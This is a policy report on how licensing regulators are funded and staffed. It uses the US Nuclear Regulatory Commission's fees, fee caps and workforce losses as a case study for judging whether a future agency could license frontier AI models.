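# Fee-funded regulators and the technical capacity to license frontier technologies

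## How licensing regulators are paid and what technical capacity means

Some activities are dangerous enough that governments require a firm to get permission, called a licence, from a public agency before it starts. Examples include running a nuclear reactor, selling a new drug and carrying passengers in a new type of aircraft. The agency can refuse the licence, attach conditions to it or withdraw it later. Under liability law, by contrast, a court deals with damage after it has happened, and under ordinary safety rules a firm can usually start first and answer to an inspector afterwards.

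Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, traces licensing to medieval England and to a 1552 act that required alehouses to hold a licence because of the disorder in them (*Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, Brookings, 2024). A licence shuts out everyone who lacks one and binds the holder to certain duties. In Wheeler's experience at the FCC, which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, broadcasters gradually wore down their obligations to fairness and diversity of voices but kept their protection from competitors. A licence therefore serves the public only about as well as the agency behind it, which needs money, staff who can tell a sound application from an unsound one, and enough freedom to turn a powerful applicant down.

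### Who pays, and who sets the budget

The simplest way to fund a regulator is an appropriation, money that a legislature votes to an agency, usually each year. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees derivatives markets, is funded by appropriations from general taxation. The Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023) describes how a legislator who cuts the CFTC's budget can give the savings to another agency in the same bill, so the CFTC competes with other agencies for money.

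Under another arrangement, the agency collects fees that reimburse its appropriation. Congress decides what the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) may spend, and the SEC then sets its fees on securities trades to bring in roughly that sum. Collecting the fees does not generally entitle the SEC to spend them. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015), a study by Congress's audit office of ten regulatory fees, describes cases where agencies could not spend fees they had collected. At the end of fiscal year 2014, the SEC's account held $6.6 billion, mostly left over from an older fee formula, that the agency could not spend without a further act of Congress. The Environmental Protection Agency charged manufacturers for certifying engines, but its officials told GAO that Congress had never released that money to the certification programme, which ran on ordinary appropriations instead. The Nuclear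 Regulatory Commission also reimburses its appropriation, under a cost recovery law that requires it to collect most of its budget from the firms it regulates.

A third group of agencies set their own fees and keep the proceeds. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, may charge them whatever the Comptroller thinks necessary or appropriate for the work. It can spend the money without a vote in Congress and save some for bad years. The OCC drew on that reserve when it took over supervision of federal savings associations in 2011.

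The type of fee affects how steady a regulator's income is. A service fee pays for work on one applicant or licensee, often by the hour. An annual fee covers costs that the agency cannot bill to any one firm. A levy divides costs among a whole class of firms by a formula, as the OCC does when it charges banks partly by their assets. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told GAO that yearly charges gave them a more predictable income than fees on new applications. Predictable income matters because an agency must still pay its specialists in a year when few firms apply.

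People often call all of these agencies "fee-funded", which runs two questions together. Kruly (2013), in *Self-Funding and Agency Independence*, separates them. The FCC lives on fees, but only in the amounts that Congress fixes in appropriations acts. The Federal Reserve Board simply charges the regional reserve banks enough to cover its expenses. Kruly keeps the term "self-funded" for agencies like the Board, which control their budgets as well as living on their own income. The financial regulators show that the answers to the two questions can vary independently:

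| Agency | Who pays | Who sets the yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC | Taxpayers | Congress |
| SEC | Securities exchanges, and companies that file with the agency | Congress, apart from a small reserve fund |
| OCC | The banks it supervises | The Comptroller |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as Congress designed it in 2010 | The Federal Reserve, out of its earnings | The Bureau's director, up to a legal cap |

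The distinction matters to the usual worry about fees, that a regulator will go easy on whoever pays it. A compulsory fee is closer to a tax than to a client's payment. An exchange that dislikes an SEC ruling cannot withhold its fees, and its best way to hurt the agency is probably through Congress. Kruly quotes a former SEC chairman, Arthur Levitt, complaining that Congress had too often held the agency captive, threatening its funding when constituents objected to an important rule. Tax funding therefore doesn't guarantee protection from industry pressure. Taking the budget out of Congress's hands prevents industry from using it to press the agency, but also removes Congress's strongest tool for correcting an agency that has become too lenient.

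### What technical capacity consists of

A regulator has technical capacity when it can check a technical claim for itself. This requires expert staff, tools, access to the thing it is judging, and time. Suppose a company wants to build a reactor of a new design and submits a calculation showing that the core will cool itself if the power fails. The agency needs an engineer who knows which of its assumptions are fragile. The engineer needs simulation software that the company did not write, and the computing power to run it. The engineer also needs to see the raw measurements from the company's experiments, not just a summary, and ideally the test rig. If the worst cases take three months to rerun, the agency needs at least that long before its decision is due.

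A budget covers only part of that list. It pays for computers and, if the agency's pay rules let it offer competitive salaries, for engineers. Access depends on legal powers to demand data and enter premises, and time depends on whoever sets the deadlines. A well-funded agency that lacks access or time may still have to rely on the applicant's claims.

### What capture means

A regulator is captured when its decisions consistently favour the industry it regulates over the public. The idea owes much to the economist George Stigler, although his famous article, *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. The most important benefit here is control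 over the entry of rivals, which a licence provides. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. In another example, from the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana capped a truck's load at 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

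The trucking rule is hard to explain except by the railways' interest. Much of the later literature has weaker evidence of capture, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Stigler held that one should infer a regulation's purpose from its effects, but almost any regulation benefits somebody, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. Carpenter and Moss say an industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it consistently or repeatedly turns the law or its application away from the public interest and towards its own. They therefore expect anyone alleging capture to define the public interest in terms that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of that shift.

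This is a high bar, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases. The public interest is also hard to define. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests reading it from the statutes that Congress has passed, which seems workable for licensing, where the statute usually names a safety standard. According to *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* in The Regulatory Review, there is no accepted measure of how much bias counts as capture, such as whether one weakened rule or one skipped inspection is enough.

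Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the whole regime. They add a form that Stigler largely passed over, "corrosive" capture, in which firms get the rules loosened or enforcement reduced. A licensing agency could show both corrosive capture and the kind Stigler described if it were lenient with the firms it knows and strict with newcomers.

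### Four channels, and the evidence that would reveal them

Dependence on fees is the most obvious way that firms could influence a regulator. If an agency's income shrinks when firms leave or stop applying, its managers have a reason to keep the payers content. This incentive is strongest where firms can choose their regulator, as American banks can to some extent by changing their charter, and weak where the fee is compulsory and the legislature fixes the total. A researcher could test for an effect by comparing an agency's decisions before and after a change in its funding, or by comparing how two differently funded regulators judge the same firm. Finding that the biggest payers win more approvals would not be enough, since they may have more practice at writing applications.

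Congress renews the FDA's drug fees every five years, and each renewal comes with performance goals negotiated with industry, including target times for reviews. These deadlines can put reviewers under time pressure. A reviewer with doubts and two days left may approve a drug and hope that problems surface later, but might instead refuse it, so a deadline does not necessarily favor approval. Evidence that deadlines lead to worse approvals would be a cluster of approvals just before the due date, together with more safety problems afterwards in those products than in comparable ones approved at other times. A cluster alone would show only that officials finish work when it is due.

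Staff who move between the agency and the industry may favor the industry's interests. An official hoping for a job at a firm has a motive to please it, and one who has spent a career there may share its assumptions without noticing, which the law scholar James Kwak calls "cultural capture". Carpenter and Moss mention an FCC commissioner who left for a senior post at a regulated company after casting pivotal votes in a run of industry-friendly decisions, but they treat the case only as plausible grounds for suspicion. A better test would compare the decisions of officials who later joined a firm with those of colleagues who handled similar files and stayed, and consider when the job talks began. It would also have to allow for the possibility that job prospects make officials stricter, because a strict and knowledgeable examiner can be an attractive hire.

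The remaining channel, reliance on the applicant's own data, links capture to technical capacity. McCarty's *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models this formally. In the model, the firm holds the knowledge, and the agency learns only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the policy, the closer outcomes are to what the firm prefers. If the agency's aims differ from the firm's, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself because it fears the agency will use what it learns against the firm. Tai (2016) argues in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, however, that the public benefits from the information industry produces while trying to influence its regulator, and that insulating the regulator loses some of that information.

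To see whether this reliance biases decisions, an agency or an outside auditor could repeat a random sample of applicants' tests and count how often the results are worse than the applicant reported. It could also compare decisions on claims the staff can check with decisions on claims they must take on trust. Even if decisions clearly favoured applicants, these checks would not show why. An agency might miss a flaw because it is captured, or because nobody on its staff could have found it. In the second case, on Carpenter and Moss's definition, the agency is captured only if the firm set out to mislead or steer it. Hiring more engineers would help an agency that lacks skill, but might do very little for one whose managers would rather not know about flaws.

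### The question for frontier AI

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. It would cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of US firms making them at five to ten, with development costs of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A levy on so few firms would depend heavily on each of them. These firms also pay their researchers far more than civil-service scales allow, and the paper finds technical expertise scarce in government, where taxpayers fund the existing bodies that test AI models. The models also change within months. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the company's full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only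 a few months after o1 came out. A year-long review, which would be quick for a reactor, could easily end after the developer had replaced the model. The agency would need a source of funding that gives it the capacity to judge these firms' claims in time and leaves it free to refuse them a licence.

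## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges its licensees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian uses of nuclear material in the United States, including power reactors and the radioactive sources in hospitals and industrial gauges. Each year it publishes how it calculates the fees that recover its costs. For fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, the NRC had to collect about 84 percent of its budget in fees. It charged most of that to the owners of operating reactors, including owners who had made no requests to the agency that year.

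### How the law moved towards full recovery

The Independent Offices Appropriation Act of 1952, the oldest of the fee laws, authorises federal agencies to charge an identifiable recipient for the cost of serving it. This works for a company that wants a reactor permit, but not for a study of how reactor steel ages or the writing of a new safety rule, because no single firm is the customer.

Congress addressed those shared costs in the 1980s by setting a target for the share of its budget that the NRC had to recover through fees. *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the NRC rule that sets the current charges, puts the first target at 33 percent. To meet it, the agency began charging annual fees in fiscal year 1987. The target rose to at least 45 percent for 1988 and 1989, and the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 raised it to about 100 percent from 1991, less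 a few excluded items. Congress lowered it by two percentage points a year from 2001 until it reached 90 percent in 2005.

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 replaced the 1990 statute and restored the cost-recovery target to about 100 percent from fiscal year 2021. One of its stated purposes was to give the agency the resources to meet industry's needs without unfairly burdening existing licensees when workload forecasts are wrong or reactors close early. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 then cut review fees for developers of new kinds of reactor and shifted more costs to taxpayers.

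The fee-recovery targets apply only to the budget that remains after exclusions, so they are a poor guide to who pays. In fiscal year 2015, when the target was 90 percent, the agency received $1,015.3 million from Congress and had to recover $895.5 million in fees, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Revision of Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2015* (2015). Taxpayers paid the remaining 12 percent or so of the budget. Their share was higher in 2026, at about 16 percent, even though the target had risen to 100 percent.

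Under all of these laws, Congress still approves the NRC's total budget each year, and the fees reimburse most of it. The NRC's *FY 2026 Proposed Fee Rule Work Papers* show a budget of $971.5 million and expected fees of $819.4 million, which leaves a net appropriation of $152.1 million.

Extra reviewers therefore cost the Treasury little, which may make it easier for Congress to fund them. The House Appropriations Committee presented the 2026 spending bill as increasing the NRC's funding so that it could review and license more new reactors. Congress can also cut the NRC's funding. In May 2026 the committee passed a bill with $892.3 million for the NRC, as Rorie (2026) reported in *House Appropriations Committee passes energy and water bill*. If that figure counts the same items as the $971.5 million, it would be a cut of about 8 percent, and most of the saving would go to licensees.

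### Who pays the 2026 budget

| Fiscal year 2026 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Budget voted by Congress | 971.5 |
| Excluded activities, paid for by taxpayers | 152.6 |
| To recover in fees, after small billing adjustments | 818.8 |
| Service fees (part of the 818.8) | 188.2 |
| Annual fees (the rest of the 818.8) | 630.6 |

Half of the excluded money, $76.4 million, pays for what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls fee relief. This includes help for the states that license radioactive materials themselves, discounts for small firms and an exemption for non-profit universities. Another $20.6 million goes to work on nuclear exports and international cooperation, and $14.4 million goes to homeland security. Two items totalling $38.6 million subsidise advanced reactors.

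By law, the NRC must first charge service fees for licence reviews, inspections and special projects. Annual fees cover the rest, and in 2026 they made up 77 percent of the total. Existing licensees pay more than that share because they also pay service fees when the agency inspects them or amends their licences. Power reactor licensees owe $527.6 million of the annual fees.

Existing licensees therefore pay more in annual fees if the NRC bills applicants for fewer hours than it did the year before and its budget stays the same. For power reactors, expected service fees fell from $174.1 million in 2025 to $158.6 million in 2026 because the agency had finished reviewing NuScale's small reactor design, was renewing licences with fewer staff hours, and had lost billable time to a government shutdown. The $15.5 million drop comes to about $163,000 for each of the 95 reactors.

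### How the hourly rate works

The NRC bills most service fees by the hour. To find the rate, it adds up the costs it wants the hours to carry and divides them by the hours its reviewers and inspectors can spend on direct work:

$788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 FTE × 1,481 hours) = $788.9 million ÷ 2,343,090 hours ≈ $337 an hour

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person's full-time work for a year. Federal agencies count 2,087 paid hours in a year, but leave, holidays, training and general administration take up about 600 of them. The cost figure has three parts. Pay and benefits for the direct staff come to $361.3 million. Supervisors, assistants and travel add $115.3 million. Agency support, which includes computing, rent, personnel and the Inspector General, adds $312.3 million. The NRC separately bills the cost of outside contractors on a particular review.

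| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs in the rate | $815.8 million | $788.9 million |
| Direct staff | 1,703.3 FTE | 1,582.1 FTE |
| Direct hours per FTE | 1,507 | 1,481 |
| Hourly rate | $318 | $337 |
| Agency support within the rate | $122 | $133 |

Between the two years, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected to lose about 121 direct FTE, mostly to a government-wide resignation scheme. Had those people stayed, they would have added $27.7 million in pay and benefits, an average of about $228,000 each, to the agency's costs. They would also have added nearly 180,000 hours to the total by which those costs are divided, and the rate would have been about $324. Their departure accounts for around $13 of the $19 increase. Most of the rest comes from a drop in direct hours per person, which the agency attributes partly to its rolling average no longer including the pandemic period, when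 staff took unusually little leave.

The rate rises when staff leave because the NRC saves their salaries but still has to cover its overheads. Direct staff fell by 7 percent while agency support fell by half a percent. When a commenter on the draft rule asked about this, the NRC answered that it still has to pay for rent, security and information technology to maintain its infrastructure. The 2019 Act requires the agency to hold corporate support to 28 percent of its requested budget, as far as practicable. The agency has fewer engineers, and an applicant whose review takes the same number of hours in both years pays 6 percent more.

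### What each reactor owes, and what closures would do

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission budgeted $682.4 million for work on operating power reactors in 2026. It subtracted $158.6 million in expected service fees and added a net $3.8 million for transport, low-level waste and billing adjustments, which left $527.6 million. It divides this equally among the 95 reactors, regardless of size, so each owes $5,554,000. Each reactor also pays $325,000 towards the oversight of spent fuel and decommissioning, which brings its bill to $5,879,000. Small modular reactors will pay on a sliding scale based on thermal power, but none is operating yet.

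If five reactors closed and the costs covered by the annual fee stayed the same, each of the remaining 90 would owe $527.6 million divided by 90, or about $5,862,000. That is an increase of $308,000, or 5.6 percent, for a reactor that used no more of the agency's time. Holding costs constant is a simplification, but research and rule-writing don't become much cheaper when fewer plants share them. Conversely, the Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status in late fiscal year 2025, which by the same arithmetic saved each of the other reactors about $59,000.

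Congress limited this exposure in 2019 by capping the annual fee for an operating reactor, as far as practicable, at the 2015 fee adjusted for inflation. In 2026 the cap was $6,537,000. On the 2026 figures, it would take 15 reactor closures to push the fee over the cap. The NRC can waive the cap for one year if it tells Congress in writing that the limit may compromise its safety and security mission. Without a waiver, it would have to recover the shortfall from other licensees or taxpayers, or do less work.

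### The reduced rate for advanced reactors

Since October 2025, developers of advanced reactors have paid a lower hourly rate, which is $154 for 2026. The NRC calculates it by dividing the pay and benefits of direct staff in its reactor safety programme ($282.8 million) by their total hours (1,236.6 full-time equivalents at 1,481 hours each). The rate excludes the cost of managers, offices and computer networks.

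The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Fees*, a guidance page for applicants, defines an advanced reactor as a fission or fusion reactor with significant improvements over the commercial reactors under construction in January 2019. Better use of fuel or additional inherent safety features would count. The agency intends to apply the definition broadly, so many designs will qualify for the lower rate. A developer that hasn't yet applied can get this rate for early technical reviews if it has filed a plan describing what it will submit, although this concession ends on 30 September 2030. Introductory meetings are free, and billing starts when the discussion becomes technical.

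The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges $183 less per hour at the reduced rate than at the full rate. One commenter urged the agency not to add the difference to the annual fees of existing reactors. The NRC replied that the ADVANCE Act excludes the overhead costs left out of the reduced rate from the costs it must recover through fees, so taxpayers cover them. The agency budgeted $19.4 million for these costs in 2026.

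### Fee caps, and reviews that cost more

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to adopt fixed deadlines for its decisions and enforce them with fixed caps on service fees. The agency issued the caps first, and they took effect on 1 October 2026. Each type of application that ends in a formal safety evaluation has a maximum charge. When the NRC accepts an application, it must set a lower cap for it if it can. The caps don't cover discussions before an application is submitted.

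The largest caps indicate roughly how much work a reactor licence takes. For a combined licence, which permits a company to build and then operate a reactor, the cap when no part of the design or site has prior approval is $30,145,000 at the full hourly rate and $14,590,000 at the reduced rate. Each cap is the same number of staff hours multiplied by the rate, plus the same contract costs. Because the rates differ by $183 an hour, the caps imply 85,000 staff hours and $1.5 million in contract costs. At 1,481 direct hours per person per year, that is 57 people working for a year on one application.

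The NRC based these caps on the costs of its past reviews, adjusted for inflation. It excluded outliers, such as reviews in which the applicant had not been diligent, and allowed for savings that it expects from recent reforms but has not yet made.

Only "applicant failure" can raise a cap. To qualify, the applicant's conduct must have been within a diligent applicant's control, must not be due to the NRC, and must cause a substantial delay or a significant increase in work. *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps* (2026), an NRC staff manual, gives examples such as poor answers to reviewers' questions, major design changes after the agency has accepted the application, and refusal to give access to proprietary information. Treating such a refusal as applicant failure gives reviewers some help in getting data, since an applicant that withholds the data they need may have to pay for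 the delay.

If a new design raises a difficult safety question that nobody foresaw and a diligent applicant could not have avoided, the applicant has not failed, so the cap stays the same however many hours the answer takes. The manual covers a milder case, in which the staff's initial estimate exceeds the maximum for that type of application. The maximum still applies, and the project manager must plan with senior managers to avoid or mitigate an overrun.

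If the combined-licence review above took 100,000 hours instead of 85,000, the NRC would be unable to bill for $5.1 million of its work, priced at the full rate. The agency calls overruns unlikely and promises to finish the review if one occurs. It says neither applicants nor licensees will pay the excess through service fees or annual fees, and it cites the exclusions in the 2019 Act as the legal means of handling it. Taxpayers would probably pay instead. But Congress has already fixed the agency's total budget for the year, so an overrun would bring in no new staff, and the agency would have to take the extra 15,000 hours from other work.

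Some commenters expected the caps to make staff reluctant to do work that might exceed one, and to tempt applicants to delay. Others argued that doing unbilled work would breach the NRC's duty to recover costs. The NRC rejected these objections. In its view, a cap pushes reviewers to find the important safety issues early and applicants to submit complete applications. When the NRC proposed the caps, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said it needed to "cultivate accountability internally, incentivize applicants, and lower barriers".

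Both sides describe incentives that could well exist. A cap discourages padding, and a developer raising money from investors benefits from knowing its largest possible bill. But a cap also gives a reviewer with doubts late in an expensive review a reason to drop them, which hourly billing did not, and the agency's answer to this concern relies mostly on project controls and dashboards. The caps are two months old, too recent to show how reviewers behave near the limit. Reviews that raise novel safety questions and run close to their caps would be the most important to monitor.

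### The case for cost recovery, and the objections

The basic argument for charging licensees is that they benefit from the licence and create the risk, so taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for overseeing them. Hourly bills also give applicants a reason to submit careful applications, since each round of questions costs them money, though where fees are capped, this incentive ends once the bill reaches the cap.

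The system also does not make the NRC especially dependent on any one payer. The agency charges for hours worked, so it earns nothing extra by approving an application. A single reactor's annual fee is compulsory and comes to about 0.6 percent of the agency's budget. If the reactor closes, other licensees make up most of the loss.

Licensees, rather than the NRC, bear most of the instability in fee income that critics of fee funding object to. After Congress approves the budget, the agency adjusts its annual fees to raise the required sum, so a drop in applications or a series of closures raises other firms' bills before it reduces the agency's income. The bills have been fairly predictable recently. In its 2026 budget request, the NRC forecast an annual reactor fee of $5.540 million, and it eventually charged $5.554 million. The arrangement would be harder to maintain if enough reactors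 closed to push fees up to the ceiling, which is presumably why Congress attached a safety waiver to the ceiling.

Expertise is harder to fund before there are applicants to bill. The NRC has to hire and train engineers who understand reactors cooled by molten salt or gas some years before the first serious application if it wants to have that expertise. Without an exclusion, the cost would go into the annual fees of today's reactors. Nearly all of these are cooled by ordinary water, and their owners may see the new designs as competitors. The owners would have good grounds to object, and an agency that wanted to avoid a dispute would be inclined to hire late.

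In 2019 Congress excluded the cost of developing "regulatory infrastructure" for advanced reactors from fee recovery, so taxpayers pay for it. The same Act excludes university research and a grant programme meant to sustain nuclear science and engineering as disciplines. The principle seems right, but the sum is modest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission budgeted $19.2 million (2 percent of its budget) for the infrastructure work in 2026, down from $23.8 million the year before. According to its work papers, one direct full-time equivalent costs about $497,000 a year including overheads, so the money would support roughly 39 people if none of it went on software or experiments. The exclusion expires on 1 January 2031, and the Commission must tell Congress by the end of 2029 whether it is still needed.

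A further objection is that firms that pay for a regulator will lobby for a smaller one. When Congress cuts $10 million from the NRC's shared work, reactor owners save most of it, whereas the benefit of an extra inspector or a research programme goes mainly to people living near the plants. The NRC received ten sets of comments on its 2026 fee proposal. Several complained about the size of its budget, and several asked it to use money left over from earlier years to lower annual fees. The agency replied that it needed direction from Congress to do that, and that Congress had only directed it to put $12.4 million of such money into a university programme.

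It is normal for licensees to ask for lower fees, and some of their requests may have merit, since the agency spends nearly a third of its budget on support. The budget was $43.8 million lower in 2026 than in 2015, and because consumer prices rose by more than a third over that time, it bought about 30 percent less. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the cuts don't amount to regulatory capture without evidence that the industry caused them and that safety suffered.

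## Nuclear Regulatory Commission staffing when applications surge

The NRC can adjust its fees every year, but recruiting and training an engineer who can evaluate a reactor takes much longer. This delay matters most when applications surge, often for unfamiliar designs. The NRC has faced two such surges since 2005. In the first, it hired early, but utilities never built most of the reactors. In the second, applications for advanced designs began to arrive shortly before the agency started losing staff at nearly twice its usual rate.

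### The wave that mostly failed to arrive

In 2005 Congress offered tax credits and loan guarantees to companies that built new reactors, and the NRC began hiring people to review the applications it expected. Its staff grew from about 3,100 full-time equivalents in 2005 to nearly 4,000 in 2010. Between 2007 and 2009, companies filed 18 applications for combined licences, covering 28 large reactors. All the designs used ordinary water as a coolant, as did the plants the agency already regulated.

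Shale gas then made gas-fired electricity cheap, and demand for power stopped growing. Applicants withdrew eight of the applications and suspended two. The NRC granted the other eight, which covered 14 reactors, but utilities finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The owners of the Summer plant in South Carolina abandoned two more in 2017, partway through construction.

The agency now had more reviewers than it needed, and the owners of existing reactors, whose annual fees paid for them, had good reason to want it smaller. In 2014 the NRC started Project Aim, a programme to shrink its workforce to fit its workload. By January 2022 its staff had fallen by about a third from the peak, to the 2,686 reported in the NRC's *August Senate EPW Request* (2025), a set of answers to senators.

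Hiring early may not have been a mistake, since without the extra staff the agency would have become the bottleneck if utilities had gone ahead. But reactor owners could see the cost of surplus staff on their bills, while a shortage of reviewers would have become apparent only years later.

### Losing staff as new designs arrived

The NRC had started to grow again before 2025. Its headcount, excluding the inspector general's office, rose from 2,812 in January 2024 to 2,885 on 19 January 2025, the day before President Trump took office. The new administration froze federal hiring and offered employees a deferred resignation, which let them stop work and stay on the payroll for some months before leaving.

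The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost 510 permanent employees and gained 59 between 1 January 2025 and 19 April 2026, its personnel chief told commissioners in the agency's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026). About two-thirds of those who left retired, and 112 had taken the deferred resignation offer. At its usual attrition rate of about 7 percent a year, the agency would have lost some 260 employees over the same period.

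The hiring freeze made those losses much harder to replace. In 2024, the NRC had hired 73 more people than it lost. Under the freeze, it could fill only mission-critical posts that matched a list approved by the government's central personnel office. That office lifted the freeze for the NRC in January 2026.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lost 357 people and hired 72 in the nine months to June 2026, according to its quarterly report to Congress, *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). Hiring picked up in the last three of those months, when the agency hired 55 people and lost 68, although the hires may include some of the roughly 50 student interns who started that spring. The agency expected to use 2,453 full-time equivalents (FTE) over the fiscal year, while its budget allowed for 2,802.

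Every Nuclear Regulatory Commission employee, including critical staff, was eligible for the resignation offer. The agency told senators that it had covered most of the vacant duties by reassigning them to colleagues and dropping some low-priority work. Those who accepted included a reactor systems engineer who worked on advanced reactors, several reliability and risk analysts, geotechnical and materials engineers, and a senior groundwater hydrologist. In just one of the agency's four regions, six senior resident inspectors, who work full-time at power plants, accepted the offer.

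The NRC also lost its general counsel and its executive director for operations, who runs the staff. At a public meeting in June 2025, commissioners described the executive director's departure as a retirement, but *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the agency fired her. The personnel chief said a wave of senior leaders retiring or leaving for industry had left a "knowledge vacuum". Detailed succession planning had stopped for about 18 months while the agency shrank and reorganised.

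### What a reviewer has to know, and how long it takes to learn

The Long Mott project in Texas shows how much a new design can differ from an ordinary reactor. It would use four helium-cooled Xe-100 reactors developed by X-energy. For an ordinary reactor, a reviewer mostly checks whether emergency cooling will keep the metal-clad fuel rods under water and whether the containment building will hold the steam if that cooling fails. The Xe-100's fuel consists of tiny uranium particles with ceramic coatings, and its safety case depends heavily on those coatings holding in the radioactive material at high temperatures. A reviewer therefore needs to know how many particles leave the factory with defects, how many more will fail as the core heats up, and how years of radiation change the graphite around them.

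X-energy asked the NRC to approve many of its methods separately, in documents called topical reports. One covers the graphite core, another the computer programs that simulate the plant, and another the amount of radioactive material an accident would release. A further report covers how such estimates are used to set the size of the area around the plant that needs an emergency plan. A reviewer who misses an error in the estimated release could therefore approve an emergency zone that is too small.

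Staff qualify for particular jobs through self-study, courses and supervised work, and many then take an oral exam. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2025) describes a trial that gave new resident inspectors more time in the plant and shortened their basic qualification by 24 percent, or about 1.7 months, which implies a drop from roughly seven months to a little over five. Training to inspect the condition of pipes and welds at operating plants often takes years. Experienced recruits can now take a two-hour exam instead of a 72-hour course on power plant engineering, which saves time but does not teach them about helium-cooled or molten salt reactors.

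Graduates enter the NRC through an 18-month apprenticeship, which is as long as the agency's target for reviewing a new reactor. The agency planned to take 30 apprentices in July 2026, up from 23 in the previous group. It has also cut the average time to bring in an outside recruit to about 100 days. Keeping experienced people is harder, because retention payments for senior staff are reaching legal limits on federal pay. In exit surveys, departing staff most often cite telework rules, stress and pay.

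Contractors and national laboratories fill some of the gaps. Sandia National Laboratories develops MELCOR, the program the NRC uses to simulate severe accidents, and other laboratories supply programs for reactors that don't use water. But outside help is a small part of a typical review. In the NRC's cap on fees for a combined licence, contract costs account for about 5 percent of the total at the full hourly rate. An NRC engineer still has to specify the contractor's task, judge the answer and defend the conclusion. The laboratories also belong to the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power and supports some of the developers.

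In 2023 GAO found that the NRC had begun to prepare for advanced reactors but had difficulty hiring and keeping people with the right skills. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC extra hiring and pay powers, and by August 2025 it had used direct hiring for 27 recruits. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, calls on the NRC to improve how it assesses its workforce needs before a large expected increase in applications. The NRC is building software to match staff skills to forecast work, but the planning module, due in May 2026, has been delayed to December. Commissioner Bradley Crowell said at the 2026 staffing briefing that workforce planning has to identify what the agency needs and how to close the gaps, not just collect data.

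### Deadlines, a reorganisation and a rewrite of the rules

Executive Order 14300, the May 2025 order behind the fee caps, called for decisions on new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing ones within 12. The NRC immediately changed its target schedules, cutting the target for many changes to existing licences from 24 months to 12. These targets cover the period from the day the agency accepts an application to its final safety evaluation, so they exclude discussions before the application and any hearing or vote by the commissioners afterwards. The NRC still has to write the rule that will set binding deadlines for final decisions.

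The order also required the agency to reorganise and cut staff, with a possible exception for new reactor licensing. The NRC avoided compulsory layoffs. On 15 June 2026 it regrouped its work around new reactors, operating reactors, and nuclear materials and waste. It created an Office of Advanced Reactors and merged its four regional offices into other parts of the agency.

At the same time, the NRC has to revise nearly all of its regulations, which the order called for by the end of 2026. By May it had drafted 19 sets of rules. One proposal would overhaul reactor licensing and oversight, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*. New rules could speed up later reviews, but for now writing them probably takes up the time of many of the specialists who review applications. The agency's research office neither started nor completed any large research projects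 in the spring quarter of 2026.

### How fast the reviews have gone

TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming and got its construction permit about two years later, months ahead of schedule. The permit was the first in more than 40 years for a commercial reactor not cooled by water. The table lists later reviews and the schedules the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported for them in mid-2026.

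| Application | Review began | Final safety evaluation | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinch River, Tennessee: one small water-cooled reactor | July 2025 | June 2026 (complete) | 11.5 |
| Long Mott, Texas: four Xe-100 reactors | May 2025 | November 2026 (planned) | 18 |
| Pioneer, Michigan: early construction work for two small reactors | February 2026 | March 2027 (planned) | 13 |
| Belews Creek, North Carolina: approval of a site | February 2026 | May 2027 (planned) | 15 |
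| University of Illinois: one gas-cooled research reactor | May 2026 | September 2027 (planned) | 16 |

The Clinch River review finished five months early and used less staff time than planned. By the end of March 2026 the NRC had billed the applicant for $2.8 million of an estimated $9.35 million, though the lower hourly rate for advanced reactors may explain part of the difference. The agency also completed its fastest renewal ever, taking under 12 months to approve 20 more years of operation for the Robinson plant in South Carolina.

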